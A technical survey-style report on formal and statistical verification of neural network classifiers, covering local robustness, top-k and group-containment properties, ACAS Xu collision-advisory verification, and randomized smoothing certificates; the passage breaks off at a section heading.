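# Relational safety properties of neural networks, from top-k sets to superclasses

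## What a robustness certificate says, and what it means to relate several outputs

A relational safety property of a neural network is a requirement on several of its outputs taken together. For example, a classifier, which sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes, might be required to label a photograph of a leopard only as "leopard" or "jaguar", whatever small changes an attacker makes to the pixels. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that such requirements hold for every possible small change, whereas ordinary testing covers only the changes someone thought to try. Most of their work has been on a simpler requirement, local robustness, under which the predicted label must not change at all. This is stricter than many applications need and irrelevant to some.

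### The perturbation ball and local robustness

A classifier computes a numerical score (or logit) for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Small changes to an input can shift the scores enough to put a wrong class on top. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. To reason about all small changes at once, they fix a reference input *x₀*, a measure of distance and a radius ε. The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs whose distance from *x₀* is at most ε.

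The measure of distance determines which changes count as small. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, lists three measures in common use: the largest change in any single coordinate, the Euclidean distance, and the sum of the changes across coordinates. For an input with two coordinates, the corresponding balls are a square, a circle and a diamond. A proof that covers the circle leaves the corners of the square uncovered, so a radius means little without its measure.

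A classifier is locally robust at *x₀* if it predicts the same label on every input in the ball as on *x₀* itself. A certificate is either a proof that a property holds throughout the ball or a statistical guarantee that it does, with a stated probability of error. Each certificate covers one reference input and one radius. This definition of local robustness doesn't use the true label, so a network can be locally robust around a photograph it misclassifies. Li and colleagues avoid this by including the true label in the definition. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) keep the predicted label and measure correctness separately, by counting the test inputs on which the model is both correct and locally robust. Their version has the practical advantage that a deployed system can check it on inputs whose true label is unknown.

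Local robustness breaks down into comparisons between pairs of classes. Write *s_i(x)* for the score of class *i* on input *x*, and let *y* be the label predicted at *x₀*. For any other class *j*, define the worst-case margin

*M(y, j)* = the minimum, over all *x* in the ball, of *s_y(x)* − *s_j(x)*.

If *M(y, j)* is positive, *y* scores higher than *j* everywhere in the ball. Leaving aside ties, which some definitions allow and others count as failures, the classifier is locally robust exactly when this holds for every *j* other than *y*. Local robustness is therefore a conjunction of comparisons, one for each rival of *y*. The CIFAR-100 image dataset has 100 classes, which makes 99 comparisons that a researcher can prove separately. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine them into one number, the smallest lead of *y* over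 any rival, which has to stay above zero throughout the ball.

### What counts as a proof

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns true, false or unknown. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. An answer of true certifies the property only if the verifier is sound. Incompleteness is less serious, since it means that the verifier fails to prove the property for some networks that satisfy it.

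Papers define "sound" and "complete" differently. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, call a verifier sound if it reports that a property holds if and only if it does, and complete if it always terminates. A tool that never certifies wrongly but sometimes stops without an answer would be sound and incomplete under the definitions of Szász and colleagues, but unsound under those of Boetius and Leue. The rest of this report uses the definitions of Szász and colleagues, which are more common.

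Li and colleagues point out that complete verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm runs in a manageable time on every large network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Many practical methods therefore compute a lower bound on each margin *M(y, j)* rather than its exact value. They pass the whole ball through the network layer by layer, and at each nonlinear step they replace the exact set of possible values with a simpler, larger set that contains it. A positive bound proves the comparison, but a negative one is inconclusive because the larger set may contain combinations of scores that no input produces.

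The result can be a false alarm, a supposed counterexample that does not violate the property when one runs the network on it. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, branch and bound, which splits the problem in two and bounds each half separately. The split is often at the zero point of a ReLU, a unit that passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. On either side of zero the unit is linear and needs no enlargement, so the bounds tighten. If the bounds prove the property for both halves, the original property holds. If they fail for one half, the method splits that half again.

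The scoring of the field's annual tool competition shows how much weight the field puts on soundness. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, earned nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers usually did not know the right answer beforehand, so when two tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to produce an input on which the network violated the property. If it did not, the organisers judged its answer wrong.

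Statistical certificates allow a small chance of error. In the definition of Li and colleagues, if the ball contains a counterexample, a statistical method must refuse to certify with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small number fixed beforehand, such as 0.001. The randomness comes from the method's own sampling. The certificate covers the entire ball, and α bounds the chance that the method issues it wrongly, not the share of the ball that may be unsafe. The best-known method of this type is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the vote. Its certificate applies to the vote, not to the underlying network's behaviour on a single clean input. Leino and Fredrikson object that smoothing needs hundreds of thousands of samples for a conclusive result. However, it scales better than complete methods. When Li and colleagues surveyed the field in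 2020, smoothing had reached ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many fine-grained classes, while the complete methods had got no further than CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes.

Even a deterministic proof usually describes an idealised network that computes with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of operations affects the result. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 0 in double precision with downward rounding if the machine works from left to right, and to 1 if it subtracts first. They built networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular precision or order of operations triggers, and these misled every verifier they tested. This deliberate attack does not show that ordinary networks routinely break their certificates, but it does show that a proof about the idealised network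 may not hold for the program that runs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the standard language for verification problems, therefore requires whoever writes a problem to state explicitly when a real-number analysis is sufficient. The gap affects all the properties below in the same way, since it concerns the arithmetic that produces the scores and not the conditions placed on them.

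### Four ways to relate the scores

Top-*k* accuracy is a looser standard for image classification than requiring the right class to score highest. It counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the *k* highest-scoring classes, called the top-*k* set. Two natural safety properties correspond to this standard, and they behave differently.

*Label retention* requires one chosen label, such as the true one, to stay in the top-*k* set on every input in the ball. Up to *k* − 1 other classes may overtake it, and these classes may differ from input to input. *Top-k set invariance* requires the set to contain the same classes throughout the ball as at *x₀*, though their order may change. Leino and Fredrikson prefer to start from set invariance. They argue that top-*k* accuracy is useful precisely when any class in the set could be the right one, so no single class deserves special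 protection.

Set invariance is again a conjunction, in which each of the *k* classes inside the set must score higher than each class outside it, everywhere in the ball. For the top five of 100 classes, that makes 5 × 95 = 475 comparisons, against 99 for local robustness. Set invariance is not a relaxation of local robustness. Leino and Fredrikson explain that a point can be top-1 robust but not top-2 robust, because the first class may be far ahead while the second and third are close enough to change places.

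*Group containment* starts from a set of classes *G* and requires the prediction to stay inside *G* throughout the ball. Within the group it may change freely. The group may be a superclass, meaning a group of related classes fixed in advance, like the 20 groups of five into which CIFAR-100 divides its classes; or it may be an affinity set, Leino and Fredrikson's term for classes that a model may leave unseparated because confusing them is tolerable. Written out, containment is the condition that

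for every *x* in the ball there is a class *g* in *G* such that *s_g(x)* > *s_o(x)* for every class *o* outside *G*.

The words "there is" put a disjunction inside the property. At each input, at least one member of the group must outrank every outsider, but that member may differ from one input to the next. Moving "there is a class *g*" to the front of the sentence would give a much stronger condition, requiring the same member to outrank every outsider at all inputs. When *G* is the top-*k* set at the reference input, top-*k* set invariance is also stronger than containment, because it requires every member of *G*, not just one, to outrank every outsider at each input.

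Local robustness fails if any rival class scores at least as high as *y*, which takes a single comparison, whereas containment fails only if some outsider scores at least as high as every member of the group on the same input. For a CIFAR-100 superclass, a tool therefore has to rule out 95 possibilities, one for each outsider, and each requires five comparisons to hold at the same time. The competition format that Kaulen and colleagues describe can express this, because it allows a counterexample to be described as a list of alternatives, each with several conditions. Verifiers prove a property by showing that no input fits that description. Expressing the problem this way does not make it easy to solve, because the five comparisons for each outsider have to be considered together, while the 99 comparisons of local robustness can be proven independently.

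The *forbidden target* property requires that the classifier not predict a given label, or any label in a set *T*, anywhere in the ball. It protects against targeted attacks, in which the adversary wants one particular answer, rather than undirected attacks, in which any wrong answer is enough. Leino and Fredrikson note that protection against targeted attacks requires a weaker guarantee than local robustness, and that work on certification had mostly not addressed it.

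Forbidding a set of classes *T* is logically a containment requirement, because the prediction avoids *T* exactly when it lies in the complement of *T*. For example, forbidding one class out of 100 means requiring the prediction to be one of the other 99. When only a handful of confusions would be dangerous, the designer has a shorter list to write by naming the forbidden labels instead of the allowed ones. To prove that a forbidden label *t* is never predicted, it is sufficient to make a single comparison and show that the reference label *y* always beats *t*, which is the case if *M(y, t)* is positive. This condition is not necessary, because a third class may score higher than *t* at inputs where *y* scores lower.

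### A worked example

A classifier with a single number *t* as its input and three classes is enough to pull these properties apart. Its scores are

*a* = *t*, *b* = −*t*, *c* = −0.2.

The reference input is *t* = 0.1 and the radius is 0.9, so the ball is the interval from −0.8 to 1.0. At the reference input the scores are 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, so the prediction is *a* and the top-2 set is {*a*, *b*}. The points where two scores tie divide the ball into four smaller intervals.

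| Input | Order of the scores | Prediction | Top-2 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 to −0.2 | *b*, *c*, *a* | *b* | {*b*, *c*} |
| −0.2 to 0 | *b*, *a*, *c* | *b* | {*a*, *b*} |
| 0 to 0.2 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* | {*a*, *b*} |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | *a*, *c*, *b* | *a* | {*a*, *c*} |

Containment in {*a*, *b*} holds because the larger of *t* and −*t* is never below zero, while *c* always scores −0.2. Local robustness fails because the prediction is *b* at every negative input. Top-2 set invariance also fails, because at *t* = 0.5 the scores are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.2, and *c* has replaced *b* in the set. At *t* = −0.5, *a* drops to third place, so retention of *a* in the top 2 fails too. No label stays in the top 2 across the whole ball. Class *c* is in the top-2 set on more than three quarters of the interval but is never the prediction.

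The same table also covers the forbidden target. The classifier never predicts *c*, which is equivalent to containment in {*a*, *b*}. The short proof doesn't work here because *a* scores below *c* for inputs under −0.2, and *b* scores below *c* for inputs above 0.2. But at least one of them scores above *c* on every input.

The example also produces a false alarm. Over the ball, *a* ranges from −0.8 to 1.0 and *b* from −1.0 to 0.8. A method that kept only these ranges would have to allow for *a* = −0.8 together with *b* = −1.0, which would make *c* the largest output. No input yields that pair, because *b* always equals −*a*. Splitting the interval at zero repairs the proof, because *a* is at least 0 on the right half and *b* is at least 0 on the left, so one of them always exceeds −0.2.

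How large the radius can be depends on the property. Around *t* = 0.1, local robustness holds for any radius below 0.1, since the prediction changes at *t* = 0. Top-2 set invariance has the same limit, but because the top-2 set changes at *t* = 0.2. The class *a* stays in the top 2 up to a radius of 0.3, and containment in {*a*, *b*} holds for any radius.

The first two limits coincide only because of the choice of reference input. With the reference at 0.15 and a radius of 0.1, *a* is the prediction from 0.05 to 0.25, so local robustness holds, but *c* overtakes *b* near the upper end and the top-2 set changes. With the reference at 0.05 and the same radius, the top-2 set stays constant but the prediction flips at zero. Label retention can also hold when containment fails. With the reference back at 0.1 and a radius of 0.25, *a* stays in the top 2 throughout, but the classifier predicts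 *b* at *t* = −0.1, so containment in the group {*a*, *c*} fails. In general, a certificate for one of these properties is not evidence for another, so readers need to know which property was certified to interpret a published rate of certified inputs.

### Two meanings of "relational"

All four properties so far relate the scores that a network computes on a single input. Boetius and Leue define an ordinary property as a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and a network satisfies it if every input in the first set leads to an output in the second. The four properties fit this definition. For containment, the acceptable outputs are the lists of scores in which the highest-scoring member of *G* scores above every class outside *G*. Anyone can check a suspected violation by running the network once.

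Much of the verification literature uses "relational" differently, to mean a relation among several runs of a network. Fukuda and colleagues use the word this way. Their main example is global robustness, which requires that a given output differ by at most δ between any two inputs within ε of each other, with neither input fixed in advance. Because the property compares two runs, no single run can violate it.

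Requirements of this second type are hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a property of several runs taken together, which no single run can satisfy or violate alone. The term comes from computer security, where Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, used it for policies such as a limit on a system's mean response time over all executions. One slow response does not violate such a limit, because the mean also depends on the other responses. Their formal definition is broader. They model a system as the set of its possible runs and a hyperproperty as the set of systems that a policy allows, so every ordinary property has a corresponding hyperproperty. The hyperproperties that matter for neural networks are those that ordinary properties cannot express.

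Local robustness is a property of single runs, even though its definition compares the predictions on *x* and *x₀*. Because *x₀* is fixed, one can run the network on it once and treat the resulting label as a constant. In the worked example the constant is *a*, and the requirement becomes "the prediction on *t* is *a*", which each run satisfies or violates on its own. Boetius and Leue explain that global robustness has no fixed reference point, so there is no label to compare against until one has run the network a second time. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, accordingly class local robustness as an ordinary safety property and global robustness as a 2-safety property, whose counterexamples are pairs of runs. Top-*k* set invariance becomes a one-run property in the same way, with a constant set in place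 of the constant label.

The distinction matters for tools because version 1.0 of the standard that Roy and colleagues revised could describe only one network with one input and one output. That is enough for the four properties above, but to compare runs, users first had to merge several copies of the network into one.

It also changes which requirements make sense. Without a fixed reference, local robustness would require any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same label. Boetius and Leue observe that this forces the network to give every input the same label, because a chain of small steps connects any input to any other. The worked example violates this requirement for every ε, however small, because inputs on either side of zero can receive different labels. Yet it satisfies the version of Fukuda and colleagues with δ = ε, since *a* and *b* change exactly as much as *t*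 does and *c* does not change. Requiring the prediction to lie in a named group does not force all inputs to share one label. "The prediction lies in {*a*, *b*}" remains a one-run property even when it covers every possible input, and the worked example satisfies it on the entire number line. It becomes a hyperproperty only when the group is left open, as in the requirement that any two nearby inputs receive labels from the same superclass.

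## Aircraft collision advisories: which manoeuvres may replace which

When the labels are instructions to turn an aircraft, some misclassifications are much worse than others. A drone that should turn sharply left is still turning in the correct direction if it turns gently left, but if it turns right it may fly towards the aircraft it is trying to avoid. Researchers used ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as an early test case for properties that restrict which label may replace which.

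### Five advisories and a reversed score

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to verify a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it as part of a new family of such systems. ACAS Xu takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It gives one of five advisories. *Clear of conflict* (COC) means the drone can keep its course. *Weak left* and *weak right* call for a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and *strong left* and *strong right* for a turn of 3 degrees per second.

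The developers stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time to loss of vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). It takes the remaining five measurements as input and has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

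The networks score each advisory and select the one with the lowest score. This reverses the usual convention, so every comparison changes direction. "The network never advises COC" means that COC never has the lowest score, and the worst advisory is the one with the highest score.

### Properties that order or exclude advisories

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks. The first only caps the score of COC at 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow. The other nine concern the order of the scores.

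| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | COC is not the worst advisory | Violated on 35 networks, proved on 1 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead, approaching | Not COC | Proved on 42 networks |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone flies | Not COC | Proved on 42 networks |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved on 1 network |
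| 6, 10 | Intruder far away | COC | Proved on 1 network each |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong left nor strong right | Timed out on 1 network |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | COC or weak left | Violated on 1 network |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Proved on 1 network |

Properties 3, 4 and 7 are forbidden-target requirements, and property 8 is group containment for {COC, weak left}. They apply to ranges of distances, angles and speeds that describe a type of encounter, rather than to a perturbation ball around one reference input. They do not assume an attacker, since ordinary flight could produce these inputs.

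Property 8 covers an intruder up to 60,760 feet away, behind the drone and to its right, on almost the same heading. The two aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds, and the drone is already turning gently left. Both permitted answers seem reasonable here, because there is no urgent threat and continuing the turn takes the drone away from the intruder's side. Requiring a single answer throughout such a large region would be harder to justify. After about 11 hours of computing, Katz and colleagues found an input for which the network gave one of the other three advisories. This output differed from the lookup table's. The same discrepancy had appeared in simulations, and the researchers reported that retraining would address it.

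A violation can mean that the property is too strict rather than that the network is at fault. Property 2, for example, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may rank COC last even when the intruder is far away.

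The proofs also cover less than their short descriptions suggest. Katz and colleagues summarise one result as showing that the networks never advise COC when an intruder is sufficiently close and on a collision course. The formal version, property 3, covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the intruder within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and both aircraft flying fast, so it does not apply to an intruder 1,000 feet away.

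### Turning a property into a query

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built for this work, either finds an input that violates the property or reports that none exists. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. Simplex starts with trial values for all the variables and repairs violated constraints step by step. A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex represents it by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function and repairs them later. It splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU is active and one where it outputs zero, only after repairing the same ReLU five times.

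Splitting on all 300 ReLUs could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, but Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of them tightened the bounds enough to settle the rest. In a comparison on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved each one within 93 seconds, while Gurobi, the best general-purpose solver tested, solved three. The implementation used floating-point arithmetic and checked the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

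The user of such a tool must specify what counts as a counterexample. For property 5, which requires strong right, a counterexample is an input on which any of the other four advisories scores at or below strong right. This condition is four comparisons joined by "or". For property 3, which forbids COC, a counterexample is an input on which COC scores at or below all four of the others, so the four comparisons are joined by "and".

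Property 8 needs both connectives. Negating it literally gives "weak left is not the lowest and COC is not the lowest". Each half can come true in four ways, which makes 16 combinations. But if neither of the two permitted advisories has the lowest score, one of the other three must have it, and that one beats both. Writing *s* for the scores, the counterexample condition shrinks to three alternatives:

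(*s*_weak right ≤ *s*_COC and *s*_weak right ≤ *s*_weak left), or

(*s*_strong left ≤ *s*_COC and *s*_strong left ≤ *s*_weak left), or

(*s*_strong right ≤ *s*_COC and *s*_strong right ≤ *s*_weak left).

With ≤, a tie counts as a violation. A solver that accepts only constraints joined by "and" can check the three lines as separate queries. The property holds exactly when none of them has a solution.

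VNN-LIB, the language of the annual competition VNN-COMP, can express such lists of alternatives directly, for both inputs and outputs. Property 6 needs an "or" on the input side because it covers intruders more than 0.7 radians to the left or more than 0.7 radians to the right, but not those in between. Under version 1.0, every team had to write its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax as a result. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that version 2.0 has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers, and that every benchmark in the competition's regular track was available in it.

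### The same networks in the 2026 competition

The ACAS Xu networks were still among the benchmarks in 2026. α,β-CROWN, which entered every benchmark, won overall, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN uses graphics processors to compute bounds on a network's scores and combines these bounds with branch and bound. For smaller networks it can also use mixed integer programming, with yes-or-no variables for whether each ReLU is active. The overall ranking adds up the tools' results from many benchmarks, so it does not show which tool was best on ACAS Xu.

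The competition's time limits give an idea of how expectations have changed. Ladner and colleagues state that the limits for all the problems in a benchmark may not total more than six hours, whereas Reluplex spent about 11 hours on property 8 and about 50 on property 6. The hardware is different too, so any speed-up is not due to better algorithms alone.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples, which matters when two advisories almost tie. Earlier editions accepted an input that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the original property while another "violated" a slightly looser version, and in principle both answers counted as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organisers ran the network themselves to compute the scores. If the scores met the counterexample condition only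 to within 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof.

### Regions that are safe against one wrong advisory

Katz and colleagues specified their encounters by hand, but in *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) derived the regions from data. They took 2,662,704 inputs with known advisories for one of the 45 networks and grouped them with k-means, a standard algorithm that clusters nearby points around common centres. They kept splitting clusters that contained different advisories until every cluster had only one. This produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input. They then reduced each cluster's radius from the largest distance between an input and the centre to the average distance, because the outer part of a cluster was more likely to include inputs that should receive a different advisory.

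The method assumes that every input in such a region should receive the cluster's advisory. Gopinath and colleagues checked for one wrong advisory at a time. If the cluster's advisory is *l*, Reluplex searches the region for an input on which a given wrong advisory *l′* scores at least as well as *l*. If there is none, the region is safe against *l′*, a property they call targeted robustness. A region that is safe against all four wrong advisories is completely safe. They illustrate the use of the weaker, targeted guarantee with traffic lights, where a car's camera system must never mistake green for red or red for green, but mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable.

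This test is sufficient but not necessary, like the single comparison for forbidden targets in the previous section. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a region may fail the test and still be safe against *l′*.

The researchers ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours for each. It proved 18 completely safe. For 9 others it ruled out some wrong advisories and ran out of time on the rest, and for 3 it ran out of time on all of them. In 6 clusters it found inputs with a wrong advisory. The system's developers suggested counting these inputs only if the intruder's heading and both speeds matched those of nearby inputs that the network got right, and under that restriction 2 of the 6 clusters had no counterexamples left. The remaining errors included strong left in place of strong right, the largest change possible. The developers agreed that these were real errors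 but thought them borderline cases of little importance. How serious a confusion is therefore depends on the encounter as well as on the two advisories.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) later listed 177 regions with a proof. The network was proved completely safe in 125 and safe against particular advisories in the other 52. Requiring full local robustness would have yielded no certificate for those 52. Some of them may still be fully robust, since a partial result can also mean that the solver ran out of time.

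The proofs cover only part of each cluster because they use a different distance. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters with Euclidean distance, but Reluplex cannot express it, so they verified each region using the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, with the same radius. In two dimensions, this is like checking a diamond inside a circle. Any counterexample in the diamond is also in the circle, but a proof for the diamond leaves the rest of the circle unchecked, as they point out. The unchecked share grows with the number of dimensions. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, the diamond fills only about 5% of the ball's volume.

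### Only one step to the left or right

In the *Supplementary Material* to their paper, Leino and Fredrikson attribute a different property to DeepSafe. They call a ball a targeted safe region if the advisory changes within it by at most one step to the left or right on the scale strong left, weak left, COC, weak right, strong right. This does not match the 2017 definition, which excludes one named wrong advisory at a time. The conference version of *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes targeted robustness as protection against a specific target label. The one-step rule is best read as Leino and Fredrikson's own property, inspired by DeepSafe.

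They express the rule through affinity sets, each a pair of neighbouring advisories. Within a ball around an input labelled weak left, the network may output weak left and strong left, or weak left and COC, but not all three. No set contains both a left and a right turn, so a certificate rules out the left-right reversals that DeepSafe found.

Neighbouring advisories are not always safe substitutes. The rule allows COC to replace a weak turn everywhere, including in encounters where properties 3 and 4 forbid COC because the intruder is directly ahead. It also rejects a region containing weak left, COC and weak right, which property 7 would accept. A system might need both the one-step rule, which limits how far the advisory can move under small changes to the input, and the properties of Katz and colleagues, which specify the advisories that suit a given encounter.

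Leino and Fredrikson report that DeepSafe took 7.6 hours on average for each point it certified, and that 16% of the points timed out after 12 hours. These figures do not match the 2017 results on 40 clusters, where 3 clusters timed out on every label and 9 more on some labels, so they presumably come from the larger experiment behind the conference version.

Their alternative is to train a new network that can certify its own answers. It has an extra output for rejection, which gets the highest score whenever a bound on how fast the scores can change is too loose to establish the property. Certification then needs only a single forward pass, the ordinary computation of the scores, and a whole batch of inputs takes milliseconds. Since the original ACAS Xu data are not public, Leino and Fredrikson generated random inputs and labelled them with one of the published networks. At a Euclidean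 radius of 0.01, averaged over ten training runs, certified accuracy was 74.9% and the rejection rate 19.5%. The remaining 5.6% of inputs were therefore certified for a set of advisories that did not include the one the labelling network gave, which may itself differ from the lookup table.

Leino and Fredrikson estimated the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels at about 0.02 and used half of it as the radius. That distance depends on the sample, because the labelling network gives an advisory for every possible input. The regions for different advisories therefore touch, and a denser sample would have produced a smaller distance.

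### Why the two results are hard to compare

Going from 7.6 hours to milliseconds looks like an enormous improvement in speed. Leino and Fredrikson concede that DeepSafe offers no measure directly comparable to their rejection rate, though they call that rate comparable to DeepSafe's 16% of timeouts. DeepSafe searched for the radius at which its property holds and reported the average, so we can't tell what share of its points would pass at 0.01.

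The size of the region strongly affects the running time. When Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove local robustness around five arbitrary inputs, one proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. They measured distance by the largest change in any coordinate, so their ball of radius 0.01 contains the Euclidean ball of the same radius, and local robustness is stricter than the one-step rule. If both teams scaled the inputs in the same way, Reluplex took only seconds at that input to prove more than Leino and Fredrikson's certificate establishes. One input is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the 7.6 hours went into larger regions. In an example from Păsăreanu and colleagues, the network advises COC at every input whose coordinate differences from the centre add up to at most 0.28. This region contains a Euclidean ball of radius 0.125, more than 12 times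 the radius used in 2021.

Timeouts and rejections both leave the question open. More computing time might settle it after a timeout, but not after a rejection, because the loose bound is built into the method. DeepSafe examined an existing network, while the 2021 method needs a new one trained for the purpose, with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Its running time of milliseconds does not include that training. An engineer who has to certify a network already in use cannot choose the faster method without replacing the network, but one who is free to retrain gains a check that can run on every input in flight.

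### Correcting the order at run time

DeepSafe's proofs cover only the regions it examined, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose run-time guards, programs that detect an input outside the proven regions and trigger a fail-safe action. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) intervene more directly by correcting the network's answer. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, they add a final layer to an existing classifier, and this layer reorders the classifier's outputs whenever their order breaks a rule.

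The rules are safe-ordering constraints, which link a condition on the input to a requirement on the order of the classes. Property 8 is an example: if the intruder is behind and to the right, on a similar heading, then COC or weak left must come first. Property 1 is not a safe-ordering constraint, because it limits the size of COC's score. Leino and colleagues prove that the corrected output is safe for every input. They do not have to analyse the network's internal layers, so the computation required depends on the constraints and the number of classes, not on the size of the network. The large input range that made Reluplex fail on property 7 would not be an obstacle.

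They also guarantee that the corrected network keeps the accuracy of the original "whenever possible". The strength of this guarantee depends on the constraints. Enforcing property 2 would only require moving COC out of last place, which can leave the best advisory, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. But when the network puts COC first, enforcing property 3 means replacing it with another advisory. This can't reduce accuracy if COC was wrong, but if COC was right and the constraint was too strict, it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Experts do write constraints that are too strict, as with property 2, which 35 networks violated for acceptable reasons.

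A safe order also does not guarantee a good manoeuvre. Property 3 excludes COC but permits all four turns, so a corrected output may satisfy it and still send the drone the wrong way. The constraints can also contradict each other. If one requires strong left and another requires strong right on the same input, no order satisfies both, and the designer has to find such conflicts beforehand.

The guarantee does not imply local robustness, either. Suppose the network advises strong left on both sides of the boundary of property 8's region. The corrected system has to advise COC or weak left inside the region, but keeps strong left just outside it. A small measurement error could then change the advisory, even though both outputs satisfy every constraint.

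## Keeping the right label among the top k

Reluplex could take hours on a network with 300 ReLUs and five advisories. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes and is far larger. Many of its uses also call for a list of suggestions rather than a single answer. For example, someone who photographs a product to find it in an online shop can still pick the right item if it appears third. The relevant property is therefore label retention, which here means that the right item stays on the list. Jia, Cao and colleagues derived the first certified radius for this property in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They built on randomized smoothing because it treats the network as a black box, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's size or architecture.

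### A vote among noisy copies

Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input *x*, then labels the noisy copy with an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier. Let *p_i* be the probability that this label is *i*. The smoothed classifier predicts the label with the highest probability, so these probabilities replace the scores in the earlier sections.

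If an attacker moves the input by a perturbation δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. When the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap and the probabilities can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact limit. Take the case of two classes, and suppose that label *A* has probability *p* at *x*. Many different base classifiers would produce this *p*, so they looked for the one that loses the most when the cloud moves. It has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with *A* on the side that the cloud is leaving. For this classifier the probability of *A* falls to

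Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. No other base classifier with the same *p* loses more. Label *A* therefore keeps more than half of the vote as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). With *p* = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this bound is 0.64.

With more than two classes, the runner-up matters as well. If it has probability *p_B* at *x*, a perturbation can raise this to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p_B*) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting the lowest possible value for the winner equal to the highest possible value for the runner-up gives the certified radius

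*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*)).

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is tight. For every perturbation longer than *R*, there is some base classifier with the same two probabilities whose vote it changes. A particular network may well be robust to much longer perturbations, but nobody can prove it from the probabilities alone.

In the formula, *R* grows with σ, but more noise also hides the content of the image and makes the base classifier less certain. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct and robust at a radius of 0.5, using σ = 0.25. At a radius of 3, the best noise level was σ = 1, and certified accuracy was only 12%. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 67% to 44% between these two settings. These radii are small for a photograph. A perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel by the full range of 255 brightness steps, or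 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

### Why one attack must promote k rivals at once

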